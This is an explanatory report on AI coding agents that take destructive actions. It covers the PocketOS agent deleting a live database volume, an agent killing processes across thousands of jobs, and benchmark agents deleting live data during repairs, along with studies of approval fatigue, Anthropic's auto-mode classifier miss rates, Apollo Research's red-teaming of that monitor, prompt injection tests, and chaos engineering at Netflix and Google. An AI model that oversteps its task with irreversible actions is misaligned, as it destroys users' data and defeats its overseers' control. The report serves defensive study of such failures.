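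The drop from 33% to 24% in the last step could be chance, because each version had only 20 participants. The overall drop is convincing, but the median decision time rose from 16 seconds to 33, and people approved slightly fewer of the legitimate requests.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 60% of those seven. About 65% of these participants refused to let the assistant permanently delete an old timesheet, but only 12% refused an unnecessary phone call to the airport.

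| Setting | Bad requests, as a share of all requests | Bad requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: testers not told to expect danger | One per session | 14% |
| Hossain and colleagues: short description | 50% | 45% |
| Hossain and colleagues: consequence stated | 50% | 76% |
| Yan: approval of every action | 39% | 60% |
| scalex.dev: all threats | About 34% | About 66% |

These studies used different people and tasks, so the table can't isolate the effect of rarity. An unneeded phone call is also much less alarming than a command that wipes a disk. But the pattern fits approval fatigue, and Hossain and colleagues expect habit to become the main risk when violations are rare. Violations are very rare in ordinary work, so Anthropic's 14% is probably closer to everyday approval than the other figures.

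### Prompts and plans

In Anthropic's usage data, users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, which the company takes as a sign that many click without reading. That figure is weak evidence by itself, because most commands are safe and a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them. OpenAI reports that the automated reviewer in Codex approves around 99% of the actions it checks, and fatigue can't explain that rate. The swapped prompts are much better evidence, since everyone should have refused those.

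Claude Code also has a mode in which the agent studies the project and writes a plan, then waits for approval before editing anything. Users reject 39% of these plans.

Part of the gap exists because a plan covers many actions. If a user objected to 3% of actions, a plan with 16 actions would contain at least one objectionable action about 39% of the time (1 − 0.97¹⁶ = 0.39). Rejecting a plan is also a normal way to ask for a different feature or a simpler design, even when nothing in the plan is dangerous. So the figures don't prove that people read plans 13 times as carefully as prompts.

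They do show that people will say no when a request is about something they understand and care about. A developer can judge "move the customer table to the new database and delete the old one" much more easily than the twentieth shell command needed to do it, and has to judge it only once. This is a good argument for asking rarely and about consequential things. But an agent can still depart from an approved plan. PocketOS's agent was on a routine staging task, and a plan for that task would probably not have mentioned deleting a volume. A system that checks the plan also needs to check any serious action that departs from it.

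Developers seem to want something like this. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% wanted the agent to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that places a few confirmations where they should save the most time. Of 48 people who tried it, 81% preferred it to a single check at the end, and tasks took 13.5% less time. The experiment measured time lost to redoing work, not the prevention of disasters, but it suggests that well-placed confirmations need not slow people down.

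Showing fewer approval prompts won't be enough unless the prompts are also better. Anthropic's testers caught only 17% of the dangerous commands even early in their sessions, before much fatigue could set in. A useful prompt for Crane would have named the live customer database instead of a volume ID.

### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, from customers who let the company use their data. A model then graded each session on how severe the harm was and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm, meaning damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live database, occurred without an explicit request in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

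These sessions involved real projects, which answers one of the objections to the experiment, but they are not a random sample. Suppose that 10 of every 10,000 sessions in each mode end in serious harm, and that the safety systems flag all 10. If they also flag 149 harmless manual sessions and 407 harmless auto sessions, the share of flagged sessions that end in serious harm is 10/159 (6.3%) in manual mode and 10/417 (2.4%) in auto mode. The whole difference could come from which sessions get flagged. Users also chose their own mode, and some may have switched to manual approval because the work was dangerous. The data are compatible with auto mode being safer, but add only a little to the evidence from the experiment.

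### What the classifier misses

Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, responded to Anthropic's announcement the next day in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. He agreed that approval fatigue is real and that auto mode is better than constant prompts, but objected that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. That is a high failure rate for a defence that has to work every time. If each dangerous attempt has an independent 11% chance of getting through, six attempts give about even odds that at least one does.

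Other tests have produced both lower and much higher miss rates. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions during a two-week trial. In response, Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment, such as whether a code repository is public. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo retested with attacks that Anthropic had never had access to, and the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, so the improvement did not come only from memorising known attacks. These were deliberately hostile cases, and Anthropic cautions against treating 7% as the rate in ordinary use.

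The 17% miss rate comes from real mistakes, which makes it more relevant to accidental deletion. The sample had only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) lists what counts as user authorisation among the questions that developers of such monitors still have to settle.

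Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) focused on this weakness in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They wrote 128 tasks in which the user's goal was clear but the permitted scope or risk was not, and examined 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that went too far. More than a third of the 253 actions were edits to project files, which skip the classifier, but the classifier also missed 70% of the excessive actions it did review. Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between 81% and Anthropic's 17% to their deliberately ambiguous tasks. They published the test in April, before the strengthening.

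A classifier's catch rate, like a person's, therefore depends heavily on the kind of command it reviews. The classifier does well on commands that look dangerous to anyone and badly on commands that are dangerous only because they don't match what the user meant. PocketOS's agent made the second kind of mistake when it guessed that a volume belonged to staging.

Willison worries more about *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads. Anthropic commissioned a test from another company, Trajectory Labs, and none of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But Anthropic's latest models resisted all but 0.09% of the attacks even with permission checks off, so the test measured the models' own resistance and the classifier had few attacks left to stop. Willison wanted more independent confirmation. He doubted that any version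 of auto mode could stop a malicious software package whose setup instructions looked routine, and concluded that he should work on running agents without access to data or tools that could do harm, which would give them a smaller blast radius.

### The case for a human reviewer

The best argument for approval is that it can prevent losses that no backup can reverse, such as a mistaken payment. Narrow credentials also work in advance, but an agent that pays suppliers needs permission to pay them, so only a check on the individual payment can stop it from paying the wrong one. Inside Anthropic, auto mode stopped an agent that was trying to kill processes across about 2,000 groups of running programs. The agent had also queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of processors. A backup might have saved some of that work, but it could not have recovered the computing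 time.

Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. This advice is consistent with the experiment, which tested people answering one routine prompt after another. An engineer checking a database migration that they know could destroy customer records is doing a different task. The advice is reasonable but largely untested, because none of these studies measured how well engineers do such reviews.

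An automated reviewer can make that job manageable. In the invented example of 100,000 actions with ten destructive ones, a person who reviews every action sees one bad request in 10,000. If the classifier sent a person only the actions it flagged, with the 0.4% false-alarm rate and 89% catch rate that Anthropic measured, the person would see about 400 harmless requests and nine bad ones, or one bad request in 45. Reviewing each for two minutes would take under 14 hours. The classifier would miss the tenth destructive action, so the company would still need its backups.

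Some actions, especially those that can't be undone, should go to a person even if the classifier approves them. Claude Code has rules that force a prompt in auto mode, but they match the wording of a command, and an agent can sometimes get the same effect with different wording. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that Codex works inside a *sandbox*, an environment that restricts which files and network addresses it can reach, and that the automated reviewer handles only requests to go outside it. A mistaken approval can still cause damage outside the sandbox, but actions inside it stay confined without anyone having to watch them.

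A company whose safety depends on human reviewers can also measure how often they catch dangerous commands. Anthropic's swapped prompt was a fault injection that tested people, and it did no damage because the dangerous command never ran. An employer could run the same test a few times a month with its own engineers, on their own systems.

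## Fault injection at Netflix

Engineers were injecting faults into software long before Anthropic tried the technique on people. The best-known programme is at Netflix, the video-streaming company, whose engineers have published detailed accounts of how the tests work and what the tests missed.

### Chaos Monkey

Netflix runs on thousands of servers rented from Amazon. *A Platform for Automating Chaos Experiments* (Basiri, Blohowiak and colleagues, 2017) explains that cloud companies compete on price and use cheap hardware, so individual servers fail fairly often and customers have to design their systems to cope with those failures. Netflix wrote Chaos Monkey, a program that shuts down live servers at random. If the system works as designed, it starts replacements automatically and viewers notice nothing. Netflix had publicly described using the program by 2011, according to *Chaos Engineering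 in the Wild* (Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues, 2025).

Random shutdowns also give engineers a reason to prepare. Engineers who know that any server may vanish during the working day are unlikely to keep the only copy of something on one. This incentive may be one of Chaos Monkey's main benefits, but it is hard to measure.

### The bookmarks experiment

Chaos Monkey does not test what happens when a server keeps running but returns errors or responds slowly. Netflix consists of many small programs, called *services*, that send each other requests. Many services are not essential for watching a video. For these, programmers write a *fallback*, a default response to use when the service doesn't answer. For example, if Netflix can't load a viewer's personal recommendations, it can show whatever is popular.

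Fallbacks seldom run in normal operation, so a broken one can go unnoticed until it is needed. Basiri, Blohowiak and colleagues cite a study in which incorrect error handling caused 92% of catastrophic system failures.

Netflix built the Chaos Automation Platform, or ChAP, to test fallbacks on live traffic. *Automating chaos experiments in production* (Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues, 2019) explains it with the example of a service called bookmarks, which records where each viewer stopped watching. The hypothesis is that people can still watch videos when bookmarks fails, although they lose their place. Requests reach bookmarks through another service called API, which runs on 180 servers in this example.

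1. ChAP creates two small copies of the API cluster with the same software and settings. Each is 1% of the original's size, which rounds to two servers.
2. It randomly assigns 1% of active users to an experimental group and another 1% to a control group. Netflix's entry point labels their requests so that each group uses its own copy of API.
3. The experimental group's requests carry a second label, which makes every call to bookmarks return an error. The real bookmarks service keeps running, and everyone else continues to use it.
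4. ChAP compares how many videos the two groups start. It also compares the health of the two copies, including their response times and processor use.
5. At the end, ChAP removes the labels and deletes the copies. Another program then tests whether the differences are statistically significant.

The control group is necessary because a two-server copy might behave differently from the 180-server original even without a fault. Both groups run on small copies, so a difference between them probably comes from the injected errors. Separate servers also contain the side effects, so if the errors tie up the experimental group's servers, the other 99% of users are unaffected.

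Netflix's main monitoring data are typically five minutes old, which is too long a delay if an experiment is harming viewers. ChAP therefore counts successful and failed video starts itself, updates the counts every second, and stops the experiment early if the harm is excessive.

Other limits apply to every experiment. ChAP runs only on weekdays from 9 a.m. to 5 p.m., when engineers are at work. All experiments together can affect at most 5% of the traffic in any of the three regions where Netflix has servers. No experiment can run during a *failover*, when engineers are moving traffic out of a troubled region, because ChAP's assumptions about the volume of requests would be wrong.

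These are good ways to limit the blast radius, but the stop rule only works because the fault is simulated. Removing a label gives users their bookmarks back at once. Stopping the experiment would not undo a real deletion, so an engineer who wants to inject one needs a disposable copy of the data or a backup known to work.

### How Monocle ranks experiments

Netflix first expected teams to design their own ChAP experiments. Only a few did so regularly, even after ChAP's developers offered to work with them as consultants. The developers then built Monocle, a service that finds dependencies and generates experiments automatically.

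A dependency here is either a call from one service to another or a wrapper around such a call, which can add a time limit and a fallback. Monocle scores how critical each one is:

criticality = type × traffic × (1 + retries) × interactions

The type is 100 for a wrapped call and 1 for a bare call. Traffic is 1,000 if at least 10% of incoming requests use the dependency, 100 if 1% to 10% do, 10 if 0.1% to 1% do, and zero below that. Retries are the number of times the software will repeat a failed call, and interactions are the number of associated calls or wrappers.

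A wrapped call that most requests use, with one retry and one interaction, scores 100 × 1,000 × 2 × 1 = 200,000. Monocle then multiplies this by a weight for the kind of test. The weight is 3 for making the call fail, 2 for slowing it to just under its time limit, and 1 for slowing it past the limit. The failure test scores 600,000 and runs before the two slowdown tests, which score 400,000 and 200,000. If a test looks unsafe, for example because the call has no fallback, Monocle gives it a negative score and does not run it.

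Skipping the unsafe tests is sensible. Engineers who know that a fallback is missing can write one without first interrupting anybody's film.

The traffic term makes Monocle a poor model for testing destructive actions. A dependency that fewer than 0.1% of requests use gets a traffic value of zero, so its score is zero and Monocle never tests it. That is reasonable for a streaming service that wants to protect most of its viewers. But deletions and restorations are rare in most systems, and one request was enough to delete PocketOS's database. A ranking for destructive actions should use the amount of data a call can destroy, even if the call is rare.

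### What ChAP found and missed

Monocle's experiments exposed several incorrect time limits and showed that some services were more critical to the business than their owners had intended.

In one experiment, ChAP delayed a call by about 900 milliseconds. A call occupies a *thread*, one of a fixed number of workers, until it finishes or times out, and a wrapper has ten threads by default. If each call takes 900 milliseconds, ten threads can complete at most about 11 calls a second. In the experiment, the delayed calls occupied all the threads, so the wrapper rejected further calls and then used the fallback for every request for a while. The time limit was much longer than the call normally needed, and the solution was to shorten it.

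Some of the programme's benefits did not require fault injection. Monocle collects time limits and other settings in one display, and engineers found mismatches by looking at it. One warning was about a wrapper that timed out after one second on a call that could take four.

Basiri and colleagues do not say how many experiments they ran or how many outages these prevented, but they are more specific about the programme's problems.

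In the most instructive case, a service passed its test because the rest of the system coped when ChAP made calls to it return errors. Netflix later had an incident in which none of that service's servers appeared in the directory that other services use to find it. ChAP could inject only one type of error at each point and couldn't imitate this failure. The test result was correct, but it applied only to the fault that ChAP had injected. Recovery drills have the same limitation. A team that has restored a deleted table has not shown that it can recover from the loss of its whole account.

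In 2017, ChAP also couldn't inject faults into the calls a service makes while starting up. This gap matters for recovery because a restored system has to go through startup.

Problems that affect only a small group of users can also be hard to detect. Suppose that one brand of television accounts for 0.5% of viewing and that an experiment stops all videos from playing on it. The experimental group starts only 0.5% fewer videos, which is easy to mistake for chance. Including more owners of that television would make the problem easier to see, but Netflix was reluctant to expose more of them to it.

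Error counts are better at detecting such problems because errors are normally rare. But a single faulty device that keeps retrying can produce enough errors to look like a widespread failure. Netflix had to substantially raise the error threshold for its automatic stop, so a harmful experiment can do more damage before ChAP ends it. A program that suspends an AI agent after too many deletions would have the same tradeoff between false alarms and late ones.

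Automation also created work, because someone on the team had to investigate each apparent weakness by hand. Otherwise, too many false alarms would have made service owners stop trusting the results. Monocle tested a narrower range of faults than an engineer who knew the service could have chosen.

### Honeycomb removes a third of its servers

ChAP's experiments are deliberately small. In 2024 Honeycomb, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, tested a much larger fault by destroying a third of its live infrastructure at once. Honeycomb's *Deploy on Friday?* (2024) describes how the company prepared.

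Honeycomb uses three of Amazon's *availability zones*, each roughly equivalent to a separate data centre. It hypothesised that losing a whole zone would have "little or no customer impact". The engineers first planned to cut the servers off from the network, so that they could reconnect them if something went wrong. When they found that servers could not easily rejoin the system after a long absence, they planned to destroy the servers instead.

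To make up for that, they ran more than a dozen tests outside production. In the first, a program that sends customers' alerts stopped working, although two of the three servers it relied on were healthy. The program should have tried each server in turn, but it spent its entire 30-second limit trying to reach the dead one. Another test showed that customers using a private connection could lose up to a third of their traffic during the experiment.

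Those tests could not show whether the surviving servers would handle the extra load. Servers for incoming customer data used 80–90% of their assigned processor capacity in production, but only about 20% in the test environment. The engineers therefore shut down parts of this one service in production, first a few at a time and eventually a third at once.

They ran the full experiment on a Friday, just after the daily peak in traffic, so that engineers would be at work. Honeycomb's *Destroy on Friday* (2024) reports that errors occurred for about 31 seconds and affected about 1% of requests. Honeycomb attributes these errors to the way it simulated the loss of the zone. Some customers' queries also failed, which had not happened in the earlier tests.

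The experiment destroyed a third of the machines that process Honeycomb's own monitoring data. Customers' data was still arriving, but the loss made a graph wrongly show a large drop in the traffic reaching Honeycomb, so for a few moments the experiment looked like a disaster. Most services were back to normal within an hour or two, but Kafka, the system that queues incoming data, took 11 hours to rebuild all its spare copies.

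The errors lasted only 31 seconds, which is good evidence that Honeycomb can survive the loss of a zone, though the engineers had moved some traffic away from the zone just beforehand. The faults they found during preparation are better evidence that the exercise was useful. For instance, the bug in the alert program could have silenced customers' alerts during a real outage and took only a short fix.

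But the experiment removed only servers, not data. Honeycomb keeps at least three copies of customers' data and was confident that none of it was at risk. Those copies protect against broken machines, but much less against an agent with a credential that can delete them all.

### Does chaos engineering reduce outages?

Supporters often cite an outage in September 2015, when a fault in an Amazon database service disrupted many websites in Amazon's Northern Virginia region for several hours. Netflix reported on its engineering blog that its own availability dipped only briefly, and credited exercises in which it had moved all its traffic out of a region.

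The explanation is plausible, but it is one company's account of its own success. Netflix had also paid to run its service in several regions, and a company with servers in only one region would have had nowhere to move its traffic, however often it practised. Nobody knows how Netflix would have done with the same regions and no exercises. Moving traffic helped because the problem was an interruption. It would not help with deleted data if the system had already copied the deletion to the other regions.

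Research on chaos engineering hasn't settled the matter. *Chaos Engineering* (Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 96 academic and practitioner sources published from 2016 to early 2024. The largest group of academic papers proposed new tools or techniques, typically without fully testing them in practice. Practitioners increasingly reported their own experience. Their reports are more informative about real systems but rarely include a comparison.

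*Let it be Chaos in the Plumbing!* (Fossati, Di Penta and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 50 practitioner sources. Of these, 32 came from vendors' websites, and companies that sell chaos-engineering tools have an obvious reason to publish successes. Many practitioners were cautious, however. Only 16 of the 50 sources treated running experiments in production as a key concept, and several recommended test environments instead. Thirty-five emphasised containing the impact of experiments.

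Evidence from public code shows which faults people inject. Owotogbe and colleagues examined 1,275 GitHub repositories that use ten popular chaos-engineering tools. They found 2,410 injected faults, in four categories:

| Fault | Share |
|---|---|
| Network problems | 44.9% |
| Shutting down a server or similar unit | 30.0% |
| Shortage of processor power, memory or other resources | 22.6% |
| Errors or delays inside an application | 2.6% |

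None of the categories is for deleted or corrupted data. Public repositories include many personal and teaching projects, and companies may test for data loss privately. But the popular tools seem to be used mainly to inject faults that interrupt a service. These faults are often safe to inject because the service can restart.

No published study appears to have compared outages with and without chaos engineering under controlled conditions. Comparing companies that use it with companies that don't would be misleading, because those that use it probably also have more money and more experienced engineers. A better study would randomly choose half of a company's services for experiments, leave the rest alone, and count serious incidents in both halves for a year or two. Netflix randomly assigns users within each ChAP experiment, but neither of its papers on ChAP reports using random assignment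 to test the programme itself.

There is good evidence that fault injection finds real defects, since engineers can describe each one and fix it. Fixing them probably prevents some outages, but nobody knows how many, or whether the same engineers could have prevented more by working on backups instead. Some companies' drills have also caused outages.

### Breaking an agent's tools

Researchers have recently begun injecting faults into AI agents' environments. In most of these tests, a tool fails or a message arrives corrupted, and the researchers measure how well the agent copes.

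*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) gave agents simulated office tasks, such as booking a flight or processing a return, and made some tool calls time out, hit a usage limit or return incomplete data. The benchmark includes 1,280 runs. A simple agent design recovered from 38 of 47 faults (81%), and a design that reflects on its mistakes before retrying recovered from 35 of 52 (67%). With so few faults, the difference could easily be chance. Rewording the instructions also reduced the agents' success rate, from 96.9% to 88.1%.

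*Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) tested agents with faults based on real reports from projects using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting agents to tools. Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues classified 57,240 discussion threads from 1,774 MCP projects and copied the mix of faults they found. Across 1,350 runs, the average task score was 8.08 out of 10 without faults and 3.23 with them.

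With faults, the larger of the two models did no better than the smaller. It completed 91.1% of its tasks and the smaller completed 95.6%, a difference that could be chance. Both models were from the same family, so the result is weak evidence about the strongest models available. About 91% of the faults were permanent, which made the test severe because retrying can't fix a permanently broken tool. Some agents answered from memory, including one that converted units without its conversion tool and scored 9.8 for completing the user's request.

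AgentChaos (2026), a testing tool by Gou Tan and colleagues, damages the language model's replies before they reach the rest of the agent. It has 65 fault settings. In tests on five agent systems with four models, success rates fell by up to 50 percentage points. Empty and cut-off replies were among the most harmful faults because the agent carried on as normal. Attempts to diagnose the cut-off replies were right only 4.3% of the time.

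In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem when they disrupted messages between cooperating agents. In more than 29,000 runs, about 21% of the failures gave no immediate sign that anything was wrong. The share was 76% when part of a message's content was missing.

Silent faults like these could cause destructive actions. An agent that received only the first half of a list of files to keep might delete the files in the second half. But the tests measure the agent's performance, not whether the owner could recover the deleted files.

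Two other studies come closer to that question. *InfraBench* (2026) tests agents on repairing broken computer infrastructure. Some agents did damage during the repairs by deleting live copies of a database's data to force the database to recover. *InfraBench* notes that a server may rejoin its cluster without its original data.

In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) interrupted an agent's actions, for example by crashing its software just after it had updated a record, and then checked what the system it was acting on had recorded. In 200 cases where the action ran again after an interruption, simpler designs repeated its effect 117 times, while a design with a full set of safeguards, including a log of actions and a check of the target system after a crash, never did. These safeguards address the duplicate-payment problem that *Always-On Agents* described.

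The full design handled about one-seventh as many actions per second as the least protected one. Without the check after a crash, the software still avoided repeating actions, but in all 100 cases where it crashed after an action took effect, it couldn't determine whether the action had happened.

### Injecting a destructive agent

These studies leave open how much damage a destructive agent could do to a real company's systems, and how much the company could recover. An experiment could measure both by using such an agent as the injected fault and observing the system.

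The engineers would first build a copy of production in a separate account, with its own credentials but the same permissions, backup schedule and deletion rules. The copy should have no connection to the real system and should use dummy payment and email services, so that the test has no irreversible effects outside it. They would then write a hypothesis with numbers in it, such as "if an agent with the deployment token deletes the customer database, we will lose at most one hour of data and be back within two hours".

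The destructive agent could be a simple script that holds a valid credential and sends a fixed series of commands, such as deleting a volume, deleting its backups or emptying every table. The experiment doesn't need a language model because it tests what the credential allows, not how often a model makes mistakes. A script also does the same thing every time, so engineers can change one safeguard and run it again. Xu took this approach, recording 96 model responses and replaying them to each version of the software.

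After the script finished, the people who would handle a real emergency would try to restore the service without being told what had been deleted. The engineers would record how much data the script reached, how long the team took to notice, the recovery point and the recovery time. They could repeat the test with a narrower token, a 48-hour deletion delay or backups under another account. Companies usually guess D (the value of what an action can reach) and r (the share of it that restoration recovers) in the expected-loss formula, but these tests would give them measured values.

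Nobody appears to have published this experiment. One reason may be that the two groups best placed to run it, chaos engineers and people who evaluate agents, have worked separately. *A measurement substrate for agentic Kubernetes operations* (2026) describes the two fields as historically separate and combines them by injecting faults into a group of servers, but it too scores the agent's response. Companies may also have run similar tests privately and chosen not to publish the results.

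The experiment would have limits. A copy can differ from production in important ways, as Honeycomb's test servers did. Customers may also be unable to copy everything their hosting company does. PocketOS, for example, could not have tested Railway's disaster backups because it didn't know they existed. And a script only does what its author thought of, so passing the test would be weak evidence that the system could survive an attacker who looks for the worst possible command.

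Even so, a small company could learn a lot from a cheap version of fault injection. PocketOS could have opened a second Railway account, loaded a copy of its database, created a token the same way it created the one for its web domains, and tried to delete the volume with it. Within a minute, the test would have shown that the token could delete the volume and that the backups disappeared too.

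## Disaster drills at Google and Facebook

One person with a spare account could have run that test at PocketOS. In a large company, recovery can involve dozens of teams, and the engineer who knows the right command may be asleep or on a plane. Netflix's experiments give those people little practice, because a good fallback works without human intervention. Google and Facebook run larger drills that cut off whole data centres. Google has described a test that caused an outage, and Facebook has described an outage that its drills had only partly prepared it for.

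### How DiRT works

Reliability engineers at Google founded its Disaster Recovery Testing programme (DiRT) in 2006, according to O'Reilly's *Google DiRT*. They began by role-playing catastrophes. Fifteen years later, Google had run many thousands of disaster tests on production systems (Cahoon and Nash, *Prerequisites for Chaos Engineering*, 2021).

*Weathering the Unexpected*, Google's account from 2012, describes the company's main annual drill, in which hundreds of engineers and operations staff spend several days dealing with disasters that their colleagues have staged, often on live systems. Departments such as finance, human resources and security also take part, because a business process can stop even when its software works.

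Teams write tests for their own services, and a central technical team evaluates these and designs the biggest tests itself. Every test needs a review by specialists from several areas and a plan for reverting it. Engineers can try an unfamiliar test in a sandbox first, although the sandbox's settings may differ from production's. If a service's owners already know that it can't survive a test, they can declare a failure in advance and spare its users the outage, but they can't declare a pass. While the tests run, experts in a command centre monitor all of them and revert a test or repair the damage when necessary.

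In its drills, Google bars some of its most useful people from helping with the response, including leaders and experts on the affected systems. A team that recovers because one veteran remembers an undocumented command might be helpless when that person is on holiday. Without the veteran, the others have to rely on written procedures and find out whether those work. PocketOS's recovery similarly depended on individuals.

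*Weathering the Unexpected* recommends testing routine failures continuously instead of saving them for the annual event, because a small fault can block a large recovery. For example, engineers may be unable to recover from the loss of a data centre if DNS, which translates names such as example.com into network addresses, fails to switch to a backup.

The programme now has three tiers, as Nino (2026), a Google engineer, explains in *Disaster Recovery Testing vs Chaos Engineering*. The smallest tests cover one product and should have no effect outside the company. The middle tier covers systems shared by several products, and the top tier tests the whole organisation's response to a major event. Nino also compares DiRT with chaos engineering, which mostly simulates everyday faults and often runs automatically. Disaster tests are rarer, need more manual work, and measure recovery time and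 recovery point.

### The simulated earthquake

Google's first major DiRT outage took down the servers that manage its source code, and engineers discovered several critical functions that depended on them and had no second copy. After fixing those, the organisers simulated an earthquake in the San Francisco Bay Area by shutting down a data centre that housed many internal systems and disconnecting the company's Mountain View headquarters.

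Some teams tried to avoid the outage by moving their services from the data centre to their own workstations. This failed because the workstations were in Mountain View. The loss of the data centre also broke the login systems, which locked most teams out of their workstations. The engineers had nothing left to do, so they all went to dinner at once and overwhelmed the company's cafes.

Offices elsewhere were supposed to take over and respond to alerts around the clock. But redirecting the alerts to them required a configuration change, and the system for making that change depended on the lost data centre.

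Google's software for tracking internal approvals switched over successfully, but all the critical approvers were in Mountain View and nobody could reach them. They were also the people who could appoint other approvers. This is a serious risk for any company that requires human approval of an agent's actions. If an agent needs approval to restore a database and only the founder can give it, the agent can't restore the database until someone reaches the founder. The company should name a second approver and practise reaching that person.

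The organisers also tested the company's emergency communications plan. In the first exercise, only one person found the plan and joined the right conference call. In the next drill, more than 100 people found it, but the call could hold only 40. On another call, somebody put everyone on hold, and the participants had to listen to the music because they had no way to remove a caller. Repeating the drill was essential because the first exercise, with only one person dialling in, could not have revealed the 40-person limit.

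In another test, a data centre had to run on its generators for a long time and needed more diesel. The usual approvers at headquarters were out of reach, and the staff didn't know where to find the documented procedure for emergency spending. One employee offered to put the six-figure bill on his own credit card.

Experiments like those Netflix runs with ChAP would have missed most of these problems, because the problems were in documents, permissions and people's habits. *Weathering the Unexpected* gives no count of the defects found or the outages prevented, and a company picks its best stories to publish. The paper reports that in the latest exercise Google shut down several data-centre clusters and offices without notice, and that people handled most of the scenarios painlessly. That suggests improvement, though the scenarios change from year to year.

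### A test that caused an outage

DiRT takes hundreds of people away from their normal work for days, and building the tests requires a lot of engineering. It has also caused accidental outages and, in some cases, lost revenue. Google has not published how many outages there were or how much revenue it lost. It argues that the right people are already on hand during the exercise to contain the damage.

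Google's *Emergency Response* describes a test that went badly wrong. Engineers blocked all access to a test database, one of a hundred databases in a larger system, to find out which services had hidden dependencies on it. Within minutes, reports came in from many services that people inside and outside Google couldn't use key systems.

The engineers stopped the test immediately and tried to reverse the permission change, but that failed. They used a method they had tested before to restore access to the database's spare copies, while developers worked on the fault in the software library that services used to reach the database. Everything was working again within an hour.

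Google had reviewed the test thoroughly and believed its effects would be small, but the reviewers didn't know how the services depended on each other. Nobody had tried the reversal in a test environment, which made the outage longer. The responders also failed to follow an emergency procedure that Google had introduced a few weeks earlier, because many had not learned it yet. Google now requires engineers to test the reversal before running any test this large.

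Google fixed the library quickly and began retesting for similar faults. If each of the hundred databases became unreachable once every ten years, one of them would do so about every five weeks. If any of them could have triggered the same fault, finding it with experts watching was probably worth the outage. But Google may have caused an outage that would otherwise never have happened if only the test database could have triggered the fault.

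### Diskerase

Google's closest precedent for a destructive AI agent involved ordinary automation. While the company was closing a small server site, its automation software received two shutdown requests in a row as part of a routine test. The second request exposed a bug. The software looked up the machines in the site's rack, got an empty result, and passed it as a filter to Google's machine database. The database treated an empty filter as matching every machine, so it queued all the machines at sites of this kind around the world for Diskerase, a process that wipes hard drives.

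The machines belonged to Google's content delivery network, which keeps copies of popular material close to users. The automation wiped a large number of sites in less than an hour. Engineers first noticed that one site had stopped responding, and they moved its traffic elsewhere. Soon alarms went off for sites worldwide, and the engineers switched off all of their team's automation to prevent more damage.

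The bug didn't affect large sites because they used a different management system, and Google had built them with enough capacity to carry the full load. Within an hour, engineers had moved all traffic to working sites. Users still got responses, though they may have noticed that these were slower.

Rebuilding took much longer. Engineers restored the first site within three hours and most of the capacity within three days, but the last machines took another month or two. Rebuilding at this scale exposed problems that would not have appeared in a drill with a single machine. The installation system couldn't set up thousands of machines at once, partly because a bug limited each of its workers to two jobs at a time. Some machines got stuck restarting when their startup files failed to arrive over the congested network.

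In *Help protect your datacenters with safety constraints*, Google engineers Perot and Schulman (2018) give a somewhat different account, in which an engineer was trying to wipe one rack by hand and the clean-up took two days. In both accounts, the cause was a faulty query that matched far too many machines.

Diskerase resembles an agent's mistake because the software had valid permission, followed a wrong command exactly, and worked faster than people could react. But it was much easier to survive than the PocketOS deletion, because a content delivery network mostly holds copies and the main loss was capacity.

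Google has also wiped a system that stored original data. *The Evolution of Automation at Google* describes a database cluster of several petabytes (millions of gigabytes) in which engineers had left the first disk of each machine unused to improve speed. A year later, a program treated the unused first disks as a sign that the machines were empty and wiped all the data in the cluster. The data survived because Google had several continuously updated copies elsewhere. A deletion made through the database itself might have spread to those copies.

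### Limits on every caller

Google's automated safety check, SRSly, dates from 2009. Before an automated program acts on a machine, it sends SRSly the machine's identity and the intended action, and gets back a yes or no with a reason. One of Perot and Schulman's example rules lets automation retire at most 1% of a data centre's load balancers (which distribute incoming traffic) in any hour. Another stops further upgrades if recent ones broke the equipment.

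Here a program approves actions before they run, but a percentage limit also reduces the damage a command can do, even if the command looks reasonable. At 1% an hour, wiping every machine at the Diskerase sites would have taken about 100 hours, and engineers who stopped it after an hour would have lost only 1% of the machines.

A limit of 1% of live data would also have blocked the single request that deleted PocketOS's database. The company would need an override for legitimate deletions, and an agent should not be able to create one. SRSly's overrides expire automatically.

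Google now applies similar limits to AI agents that repair its services. In *AI in SRE*, Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues write that infrastructure tools "must be incapable of single-handedly taking down production", whether a person or an agent uses them. Each agent has its own identity and gets access only when needed. Tools must be able to predict the effects of an action without performing it.

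An agent that wants to move traffic away from a group of machines must send its request to a separate program, which checks for enough capacity elsewhere. The agent can fix minor incidents alone, but a person must approve critical operations. If the separate program detects unusual risk, it sends even a normally automatic action to a person. Engineers can also pause every agent at once. The repair agent has worked on thousands of incidents, but Papapanagiotou and colleagues don't report how many harmful actions these limits stopped.

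An automated check can also be faulty. Perot and Schulman acknowledged that bad settings could make SRSly itself dangerous, so Google tests the settings, introduces changes slowly and keeps an emergency off switch.

### Facebook's outage of October 2021

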